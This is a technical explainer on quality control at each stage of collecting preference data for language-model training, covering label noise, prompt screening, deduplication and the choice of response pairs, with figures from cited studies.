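# Quality control at each stage of collecting preference data for language models

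## What preference data is and how it is collected

Preference data record which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers of language models use them to train a model to give answers that people like, in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before this training, the model has usually learned to imitate good example answers. Imitation is limited because tact, safety and tone are hard to pin down in a single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

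The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Either a person, called a labeller, or a language model, called a judge model, can judge the pair.

### One pair and its uses

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that its information had a cut-off date and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller chose GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't show whether this was because of the correct name, the caveat or the length. "Chosen" also means only that the labeller preferred one response to the other. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement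 Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that both responses in a pair can be wrong and a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound.

To turn such labels into a training signal, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores affects which response wins:

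P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

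A reward model is a model that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference in the brackets is the reward gap. The loss is 0.13 with a gap of 2, 0.69 with no gap, and 2.13 with a gap of −2, where the model ranks the pair against the label. Each pair moves the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 for a gap of 2 and 0.88 for a gap of −2. Reversing the label on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly with a gap of 2 changes the gap to −2, so the pair moves the scores about seven times as strongly as before, and in the wrong direction.

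The trained reward model scores responses in place of the labellers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the language model being trained, so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under a frozen reference copy, then applies the same loss used to train the reward model. This raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods depend on the same preference pairs, so a defect in the pairs can affect the policy under either method.

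### Four kinds of defect

Writers on preference data use "noise" loosely, for problems that need different remedies.

The simplest error is a wrong label, which differs from what the labeller would choose with full attention and a clear understanding of the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes these errors to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by participants or administrators. The flip rate is the share of pairs with a wrong label. Calling a label wrong assumes that the labeller has a preference, which is sometimes doubtful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes "non-attitudes", where a labeller with no preference picks a response because the task requires a choice, and preferences that labellers construct on the spot from whatever features stand out.

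*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some support to that worry. In its experiment, fifty people on an online research platform compared pairs of AI responses and justified their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of those trials. This suggests that many people are not firmly committed to such choices, and that asking for a written reason is a weak check. It does not prove that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

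Two careful labellers can disagree about the same pair because one wants brevity and the other wants detail. Each label may be right for the person who gave it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classed about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset as diverging preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* treats disagreement that stems from beliefs and experience as signal to be recorded and analysed. However, a single label per pair doesn't show whether it came from a mistake or a minority view. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that disagreement can start in the text, the task design or the labeller, and that these sources interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide people along group lines.

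Some response pairs provide little or no information even when labelled perfectly, and the main harm in including them is wasted labelling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with the difference between the responses' features and with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. Identical responses provide no information because their features don't differ. Pairs with a near-certain winner provide little because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win to about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time.

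Systematic bias is a tendency across many labels to favour some feature other than quality. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery of the user's stated beliefs (sycophancy) and "prefix bias", where the opening words of a response have too much influence. Any one of these labels may look reasonable. The PRISM labeller, for example, chose the longer answer, which was also the better one. Only a comparison over many pairs can show whether labellers choose longer answers when they should not.

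### Random flips and biased errors

The cost of random wrong labels follows from a short calculation. Count a label as +1 if it favours response A and −1 if it favours B, and let p be the probability that an error-free label favours A. The average label is then 2p − 1. Now suppose each label flips with probability e, whatever the pair. A recorded label favours A if it favoured A and stayed, or favoured B and flipped:

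p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The average recorded label is

2p′ − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

Flips therefore multiply the signal by (1 − 2e), leaving half of it at e = 0.25 and none at e = 0.5.

Label flips shrink the preference signal but not the random scatter. For a close comparison, the average of n labels scatters by about 1/√n with or without flips. Dividing the average by (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, recovers the true preference but magnifies the scatter by the same factor, so it takes about n/(1 − 2e)² noisy labels to match the precision of n clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.1, four times as many at 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The increase is larger for lopsided comparisons because clean labels there scatter very little. Where 90% of clean labels would favour A, a flip rate of 0.25 raises the number needed about ninefold.

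Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same factor in policy training. They corrected the DPO loss for a known flip rate e and proved that the resulting policy's error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) times √(d/n), where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of pairs. At e = 0.25, matching the bound for data without flipped labels takes four times as many pairs. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes the same flip rate for all pairs.

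Random label flips shrink the reward gap between two responses, but the better response stays ahead on average as long as the flip rate e is below 0.5. If 90% of clean labels favour A, a flip rate of 0.25 lowers that to 70%, and the gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Wu saw this pattern in reward models he trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels reversed. The average reward gap halved at a flip rate of 16% in a small model (DeBERTa, 86 million parameters) and 33% in a larger one (Gemma-2-2B). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks as the labels do, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips. These flip rates exclude errors already in the original labels.

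*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly slow decline in accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Accuracy was 0.80 with 25% random labels, 0.76 with 50%, and 0.53, close to chance, with 100%. These percentages probably count labels replaced with random ones rather than reversed, because reversing every label would push accuracy well below chance. If so, 50% noise corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 0.25, and a reward model can still score fairly well on an accuracy test when half its training labels are random.

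Real labelling errors are not spread evenly, however. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference noise typically depends on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. Labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. When Wu reversed 30% of labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost vanished, while reversing the same number of clear-cut pairs left it largely intact.

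Errors that correlate with a feature of the response are even worse. Suppose the shorter response is better in half of a dataset's pairs, and labellers wrongly pick the longer one in 60% of those pairs but make no mistakes in the rest. The overall error rate is 30%, which looks tolerable. But in the pairs where the shorter response is better, the error rate e is 0.6, so the factor (1 − 2e) is −0.2 and the average label favours the wrong response. Collecting more pairs reduces random error but not this bias, so doubling the dataset gives a more precise estimate of an unintended preference for length.

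Adding labellers may not remove errors caused by the labellers' own condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who share working conditions can make correlated errors, which then remain in the majority vote. The paper also argues that reward models learn the resulting shift in judgements, but it infers this from other supervised learning, where larger datasets did not reliably prevent the amplification of bias.

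Statistical correction also seems to recover less when label errors depend on a feature than when they are random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a method that gives suspect pairs less weight, on problems with known true parameters. Compared with ordinary DPO, it cut the relative error by 0.25 when label flips were random and by 0.14 when they depended on a feature. Random noise can also turn into bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, because the labels no longer carried a usable signal and the reward model relied on length instead.

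### Diversity of prompts, responses and labellers

A preference dataset can have few errors and still be too narrow. Its prompts also need to be diverse, covering the subjects, tasks and levels of difficulty that the policy will handle in use. Otherwise, a reward model may score responses accurately in one field and poorly in another.

Diversity of responses means variety in how the two responses in a pair differ. If every pair sets a polished answer against a sloppy one, the reward model gets no training data on comparing two polished answers, which is what it must do once the policy is good. Developers can widen the range of differences by drawing responses from several models, but the responses are then less like the policy's own, a drawback discussed below.

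The diversity of labellers affects whose preferences the data contain. The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes one set of scores for everybody, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in expertise, attention and values can bias the reward model. A more diverse group will usually disagree more, so high agreement could reflect a narrow group of labellers as well as good data.

### The four stages of collection

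*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides preference data collection into four stages. In prompt generation, developers gather varied prompts and keep those that the current model handles badly. In response generation, several models answer each prompt. Response filtering removes pairs that are not worth labelling. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the responses, and dropped pairs with equal or extremely different scores. In human labelling, people review the remaining pairs and discard unsuitable ones.

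The scheme deals mainly with wrong labels, uninformative pairs and narrow coverage. It has no step aimed at systematic bias. An existing reward model screens the prompts and GPT-4 screens the pairs, so the biases of both can enter the data before any person sees it.

In practice, the stages repeat. Lambert describes a typical purchase from a data vendor, one of the smaller contracts at around $500,000, in which batches arrive weekly for about six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to calibrate the instructions and discards a larger share of them. Developers also want on-policy responses, those produced by the policy or a recent version of it, because models differ in how they write. Once training has changed the policy, the old responses fit it less well and developers collect new ones. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. In long conversations, each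 choice also affects the next comparison, because the chosen response becomes part of the next prompt. Hu and colleagues consider their procedure too slow for early rounds and suggest using open-source or AI-labelled data for those instead.

They also report that screening drops about 10% of the prompts, filtering removes nearly 60% of the pairs, and nearly half of the pairs that labellers review are unsuitable for training. Together, these stages leave around 20% of the material.

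| Point in the process | Share left, from the reported losses | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts | 100% | 150,000, if counted here |
| After prompt screening | 90% | |
| After response filtering | 36% | 54,000 pairs |
| After human labelling | 18–20% | 30,000 pairs |

The counts fit these percentages exactly at the filtering stage (150,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 54,000), but only if the 150,000 prompts are the pool before screening and each prompt yields one pair. However, Hu and colleagues call the 150,000 prompts "refined", which suggests a count after screening, and they mention several pairs per prompt. If the count was taken after screening and each prompt yielded one pair, filtering removed 64% of the pairs, and the original pool held about 167,000 prompts, of which 18% led to a usable pair. Either way, labellers judged 54,000 pairs to obtain 30,000, or 1.8 judgements for each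 pair kept.

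## Choosing and screening prompts

Developers get prompts mainly from logs of user conversations, people paid to write prompts, and language models. Screening can only remove prompts, so it cannot add a subject that is missing from the source.

### What each source over-represents

User logs show what people actually ask, but a few popular uses can fill much of a log. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drew on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70,000 of its more than 250,000 prompts opened with the same instruction to write image descriptions for Midjourney, an image generator. Logs also contain accidental material, such as fragments of stories or code without a question. Two judge models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, agreed that 22.9% of the WildChat prompts they rated were low quality. The true share is probably higher, because the judges sometimes gave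 passable scores to prompts that Yu and colleagues considered poor.

Developers can ask labellers to write kinds of prompts that the logs lack, such as prompts about tax law or in a less common language. But these labellers don't need the answers, so they are likely to stay close to the examples in their instructions and to write short, self-contained questions instead of the long, untidy requests that come from real work.

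Synthetic prompts resemble the examples a model is given to generate them. In Self-Instruct, a widely used method, a model receives a few prompts from a pool (eight in Yu and colleagues' version) and writes a similar new one. Software then discards new prompts that overlap heavily with earlier ones, or that contain words such as "image" or "graph", which suggest a task that a text-only model can't do.

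Synthetic prompts are tidier than real ones. Yu and colleagues removed prompts that drew short or low-scoring answers from Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. This filter kept 34% of the real prompts from WildChat and 81% of the synthetic prompts modelled on them. Part of the difference may be because Llama 3.1-8B also wrote the synthetic prompts. A dataset made only of such prompts would contain few of the muddled requests that users will send the trained model.

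### Personal data, safety and language

Screening starts with personal data, because every later step passes the prompts to more people and models. Pattern matching finds details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Finding names and medical details requires a model that can recognise them in context. Replacing a detail with a placeholder usually leaves the prompt usable.

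Pattern filters can easily remove more prompts than intended. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test set for reward models from seven public sources of prompts. To exclude role-play requests, they dropped every prompt containing "you are", "you're" or "imagine". To exclude languages other than English, they dropped every prompt with a character outside a short list, which has no accented letters or curly apostrophes. An English question containing the word "café" would therefore be removed. The two filters removed 1,276 of 5,551 prompts, or 23%. Reading a random sample of the removed prompts would show roughly how many were removed by mistake.

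To screen for safety, Yu and colleagues gave each WildChat prompt to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B three times, and classed it as unsafe if any response was a refusal on safety grounds. They classed 12.3% of the prompts as unsafe. The test partly measures how cautious the two models are, since models also refuse some harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Such prompts are useful in preference data, because a labeller can mark a helpful answer as better than a needless refusal. A developer who wants the policy to refuse harmful requests also has to keep some harmful prompts. However, pairs of standard refusals carry little information, so Zhou and Li left harmful prompts out of their test set.

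### Removing duplicates

Exact deduplication removes prompts with the same wording. Zhou and Li first put each prompt in lower case and deleted spaces, punctuation and symbols, so that prompts with only trivial differences would match. This can also make different mathematics prompts match, since "What is 7 + 2?" and "What is 7 − 2?" both become "whatis72".

Semantic deduplication looks for prompts that say the same thing in different words. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, such that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

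cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two prompts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhou and Li used a threshold of 0.70, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°, and kept one prompt from each group of similar ones. In the simplest version, software goes through the prompts in order and drops any that is at least 0.70 similar to one already kept.

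The order in which the software processes prompts can change which ones it keeps. Suppose prompt B lies 40° from prompt A, and prompt C lies a further 40° beyond B. The similarity is 0.77 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.17 between A and C. If the software processes A first, it keeps A and C and drops B. If it processes B first, it keeps only B.

| Step in Zhou and Li's screening | Prompts left | Share removed at this step |
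|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,551 | |
| Role and language filters | 4,275 | 23.0% |
| Exact deduplication | 3,563 | 16.7% |
| Semantic deduplication | 3,371 | 5.4% |

Zhou and Li also used 0.70 as the minimum similarity for accepting a paraphrase as equivalent to the original prompt. The right threshold depends on the embedding model, so a developer using a different model has to read pairs on either side of a candidate threshold to find a suitable value. Zhou and Li's threshold is unrelated to the 0.7 threshold in Self-Instruct, which applies to shared sequences of words.

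A low similarity threshold can remove prompts that share a subject but need different answers. One of Zhou and Li's test items has two prompts about armed robbery, one asking for a precise legal definition and the other for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. The best response to one is a poor response to the other, and a reward model needs both prompts to learn that.

### Topic, complexity and quality

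After removing duplicates, developers can sort prompts by topic and sample from each topic. Hu and colleagues, for example, drew prompts at random from a range of categories. Developers can also set quotas for easy and difficult prompts within each topic.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts in five public preference datasets this way, with Llama 3.3-70B as the judge model. Requests for information were the largest group in all four general datasets, at 38 to 51%. Maths made up 29% of the prompts in ORPO and 17% in TuluDPO, but TuluDPO is six times larger, so it has about 46,000 maths prompts to ORPO's 13,000. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the count may matter more than the share. Their evidence is mixed, since models trained on TuluDPO did better on one maths test (MATH) and models trained on ORPO did better on another (GSM8K).

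InsTag, a method from 2023, uses finer labels than topics. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers had ChatGPT write tags for the subject and intent of each prompt, then trained a language model to assign them. The number of tags on a prompt measures its complexity, and the number of distinct tags in a dataset measures its diversity. To select for diversity, software goes through the prompts and skips any whose tags all appear on prompts already selected.

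Selecting prompts for complexity can give a different dataset than selecting them for diversity. For example, three prompts might have the tags {coding, Python, sorting}, {coding, Python} and {poetry}. Choosing the two most complex prompts gives the two coding tasks. Choosing two for diversity gives the first coding task and the poetry prompt, because the second coding task adds no new tag.

A judge model can also rate how well written a prompt is. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3-70B rate each prompt from "very poor" to "excellent" for clarity, specificity and structure. It rated 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer2, a small dataset with human ratings, as average or worse, typically because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. In each of the other four datasets, it rated over 75% of prompts as good or excellent.

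Better-rated prompts generally had chosen responses with higher reward model scores, which supports the ratings to some extent. The exception was a dataset of coding tasks, where many "very poor" prompts had contradictory or missing requirements, but the responses filled the gaps with sensible assumptions. Real users also write underspecified prompts, and a reward model trained on a dataset without them isn't trained to judge how responses handle them.

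### Selecting prompts by a proxy's score

To find prompts that the current model handles badly, Hu and colleagues have both GPT-4 and the current model answer each prompt x, and an existing reward model, the proxy r\*, scores the two answers. They keep the prompt only if

r\*(x, GPT-4's response) − r\*(x, current model's response) > ε

where ε is a threshold they choose in advance. They don't report its value or test this step separately from the others.

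Random errors in the proxy's scores make the rule drop some prompts it should keep and keep some it should drop. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.5, and the measured difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The rule then drops 31% of the prompts on which GPT-4's true lead is 1, and keeps 31% of those on which it has no lead. Keeping a prompt by mistake wastes some labelling time, but dropping one is harder to notice because no labeller sees it. Labelling a random sample of the dropped prompts would directly check for such mistakes.

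Systematic errors in the proxy can filter out most of a topic. If the proxy barely distinguishes good poems from bad ones, GPT-4's lead on poetry prompts will look small even when it is large, and most of those prompts will fall below the threshold. A proxy that overrates GPT-4's style will keep prompts that the current model already answers well.

Even with a perfect proxy, the rule drops hard prompts on which GPT-4 and the current model make the same mistake, because their scores are close. The rule also needs a reference model that is clearly stronger than the current model, so fewer prompts pass as the current model catches up.

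### Selecting prompts by the rejected response

Yu and colleagues' method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), is based on the idea that poor prompts produce worse and more varied responses. In their main experiment, the policy writes 64 responses to each prompt and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. RIP then keeps a prompt if its rejected response is long and high-scoring and the reward gap between the two responses is small. The best run set each cut-off at the median.

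Of 20,000 prompts, 4,538 (23%) passed these three criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, only 12.5% would pass, so they overlap considerably.

Yu and colleagues trained models with DPO on the remaining prompts and tested them on three sets of open-ended questions, with a judge model grading the answers. The AlpacaEval2 figures are win rates against a reference model, corrected for answer length.

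| Policy and training prompts | Number of prompts | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, no filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, rated useful by a judge model | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, no filter, less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, no filter | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
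| Llama 3.3-70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

RIP improved every score, and for the smaller model it did so with less than a quarter of the data. It also did better than filtering with a judge model that rated only the prompts and kept about as many of them.

Better prompts may not account for all of the gain. In the third row of the table, Yu and colleagues kept every prompt but took the rejected response from the 25th percentile of scores instead of using the lowest-scoring one. This change produced more than half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and WildBench, but none of it on AlpacaEval2. The results also depend on the scorer. When Llama 3.1-405B scored the responses instead of ArmoRM, the gain on AlpacaEval2 fell from 9.4 points to 4.2, and the gains on Arena-Hard and WildBench fell to 1.4 points each.

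The length criterion needs care because length often biases preference labels too. On HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, the best run used only this criterion and raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 25.2 to 34.6. That result is evidence for choosing prompts that draw long answers, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the method.

RIP also changes what the data cover. The share of unsafe prompts fell from 12.3% to zero, because refusals are short and score poorly. The remaining data therefore contain almost no examples of refusals, and Yu and colleagues leave safety tests to future work. The limit on the reward gap removed many prompts about coding, software and other technical subjects, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts were not necessarily of low quality.

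If every response from the policy is poor and GPT-4's is good, Hu and colleagues' rule keeps the prompt, but RIP drops it because the rejected response scores badly. Hu and colleagues' data were for training a reward model, while RIP selects prompts for training the policy directly. Neither paper tests its rule on the other's task.

### A retest on HelpSteer3

Djuhera and colleagues report a result that seems to count against RIP. They used a reward model to score the responses in HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human preference labels. They then trained two models on three versions of the data: all pairs, a "RIP-style" selection of pairs with reward gaps above the 60th percentile, and pairs in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. The scores below are averages over the tests in two public language model leaderboards.

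| Training pairs | Llama 3.1-8B, leaderboard 1 | Llama 3.1-8B, leaderboard 2 | Qwen 2.5-7B, leaderboard 1 | Qwen 2.5-7B, leaderboard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.46 | 39.21 | 65.74 | 47.44 |
| Large reward gap | 63.22 | 37.70 | 65.42 | 46.59 |
| Chosen response scores higher | 63.98 | 39.61 | 66.02 | 47.73 |

The "RIP-style" filter lowered all four scores, and filtering by preference order raised all four, though most of the changes are under one point. More importantly, the retest doesn't test RIP, because it omitted RIP's two criteria for the rejected response and kept pairs with large gaps, while RIP keeps prompts with small ones. The drop in scores is compatible with Yu and colleagues' view that a large gap is a warning sign.

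The two filtered sets probably overlap. If the reward model agrees with the labels on more than 40% of pairs, every pair in the large-gap set is also in the other set. The comparison would then show that adding back pairs with small positive gaps helped, but the cause could be either the pairs themselves or the larger amount of data.

### Measuring the diversity of prompts

Indicators calculated before and after each filter show how screening has changed the pool. One is the near-duplicate rate, the share of prompts that semantic deduplication would remove, which was 5.4% in Zhou and Li's data. This rate is comparable across datasets only with the same embedding model and threshold. Another indicator is the share of prompts in each category.

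The effective number of categories summarizes those shares in one number. If pᵢ is the share of category i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is exp(H). Five equally common categories give an effective number of 5, which falls towards 1 as one category's share approaches 100%. The example below shows an invented pool before and after a difficulty filter whose proxy doesn't work for creative writing or advice.

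| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 300 (30%) | 60 (15%) |
| Coding | 250 (25%) | 180 (45%) |
| Maths | 200 (20%) | 160 (40%) |
| Creative writing | 150 (15%) | 0 |
| Advice | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Entropy H | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| Effective number of categories | 4.7 | 2.7 |

A random sample of 400 prompts would have kept the effective number close to 4.7, so the fall comes from the filter's choices, not the smaller size. Filters also shift topics in practice. When Djuhera and colleagues built their UltraMix dataset by selecting for quality and reward, too few information and reasoning prompts remained, and they had to add some back.

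The effective number of categories doesn't show which ones are common. Djuhera and colleagues sorted prompts into twelve categories, and the categories' shares give effective numbers of 6.7 for TuluDPO, 6.1 for HelpSteer2, 6.0 for ORPO and 5.9 for UltraFeedback. HelpSteer2 and ORPO are almost equally diverse by this measure, yet maths makes up 3% of one and 29% of the other.

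## Generating the responses to be compared

Once the prompts are ready, a developer decides how many responses to generate for each, which models generate them, how random the sampling is, and which two responses to pair for comparison. Labellers can only choose between the responses they are shown, so these decisions limit what a model can learn from the labels.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from weighted candidates. The sampling temperature T controls how random the draw is. If the model gives candidate i a score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). When two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher one is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 148 times as likely at T = 0.2. Responses sampled from one model at a low temperature therefore tend to be nearly identical. A higher temperature makes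 them differ more, but also produces more mistakes.

### How many responses, and which two

Drawing more responses to a prompt widens the gap in quality between the best and the worst. The table gives expected values in standard deviations, calculated on the assumption that the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed. The percentages also depend on the assumption that one standard deviation equals one unit of Bradley-Terry score.

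| Responses per prompt (N) | Best, above the average | Best minus worst | Chance that a labeller prefers the best to the worst | Best minus a random other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 76% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 89% | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 95% | 1.63 |

With eight responses, labelling is easier, and labellers choose the worse response in only about 5% of pairs instead of 24%. But the pairs are also more obvious, so the dataset has few of the close comparisons that carry the most information. Returns also diminish, since going from four responses to eight doubles the compute used for generation and improves the best response by only 0.39 standard deviations.

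A developer needs to score all N responses to find the best and worst. The scores usually come from a reward model, and picking the extremes magnifies that model's biases. If scores and lengths have a correlation of 0.16, as in Wu's reward model with the original labels, the higher-scoring of two responses is on average 0.18 standard deviations longer than the other. With eight responses, the highest-scoring is on average 0.46 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring.

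Pairing the best response with a random other one keeps the same chosen response but narrows the gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite a 2024 experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which this worked about as well as pairing the best response with the worst. Yu and colleagues' test of a less extreme rejected response, described above, supports the same conclusion.

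### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected response matters much less. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen one and π_l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

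π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the frozen reference copy, and β controls how close training keeps the policy to it. DPO favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Replacing a bad rejected response with a worse one mainly changes the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency for responses that are rare among the chosen, and the policy gives those responses little probability anyway.

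In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) give a simpler reason for the asymmetry. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making a poor chosen response more likely takes probability away from good ones. Wrongly rejecting a good response makes it less likely, but this does less harm because the policy can still produce many other good responses.

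To test the argument, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations of these responses, using prompts from two public datasets. The table gives the AlpacaEval2 scores. Before training, the model scored 12.7.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) |
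|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, raising the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has no consistent effect. That fits the results on Open Assistant 2, but UltraFeedback showed a small effect, with scores on three of the five tests improving at every step down in the rejected response's quality.

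Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses in these runs, so Pan and colleagues tested the two factors separately. With the same chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.8 points. With the gap held at about 3.5, improving the chosen responses by 2.2 on the same scale raised the score by 8.7 points.

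This result is limited because most of the effect appears on AlpacaEval2, whose judge model may give high scores to the same style as the reward model that ranked the data. On GSM8K, a test of school maths with checkable answers, moving from low-quality to the best chosen responses in UltraFeedback added only 1.1 points. The result also covers only DPO. Morimura and colleagues found that training with a separate reward model was less sensitive to response quality, though they used very small models.

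### Pairs from a weak and a weaker model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the quality of the chosen response does not limit the policy, which can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. In a small test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1. The policy had learned to add headings, and it wrote far more of them than any example in the data contained.

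Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. The result doesn't carry over to real models, as the heading test shows, because responses in a neural network share parameters, and training on some changes the probabilities of others.

Geng and colleagues also tried the idea on a full-scale task. They used the prompts from Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models and training data. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o ranked responses from many strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, with no judge. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

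| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B itself | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| After DPO on Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

Model size is a noisy substitute for a preference label, but GPT-4o's judgments matched it on 80.5% of the pairs. Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse, those in which the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred to the 32-billion or 14-billion model's. This may be because both responses were far better than the policy's own and training made both less likely.

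Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Pushing the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one moves it in a useful direction if the gap between the teachers outweighs any overlap between their errors and the student's. This overlap is usually small when the model has many parameters.

Both studies suggest that making the rejected response worse helps little once the gap between the two responses is moderate. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they matched the policy's own level, but Pan and colleagues found large gains throughout the range they tested. The choice of tests explains only part of this difference, since the weak Qwen pairs also beat the original Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval2, by 36.1 to 32.8. Both studies found smaller gains when the chosen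 responses were well below the policy's level.

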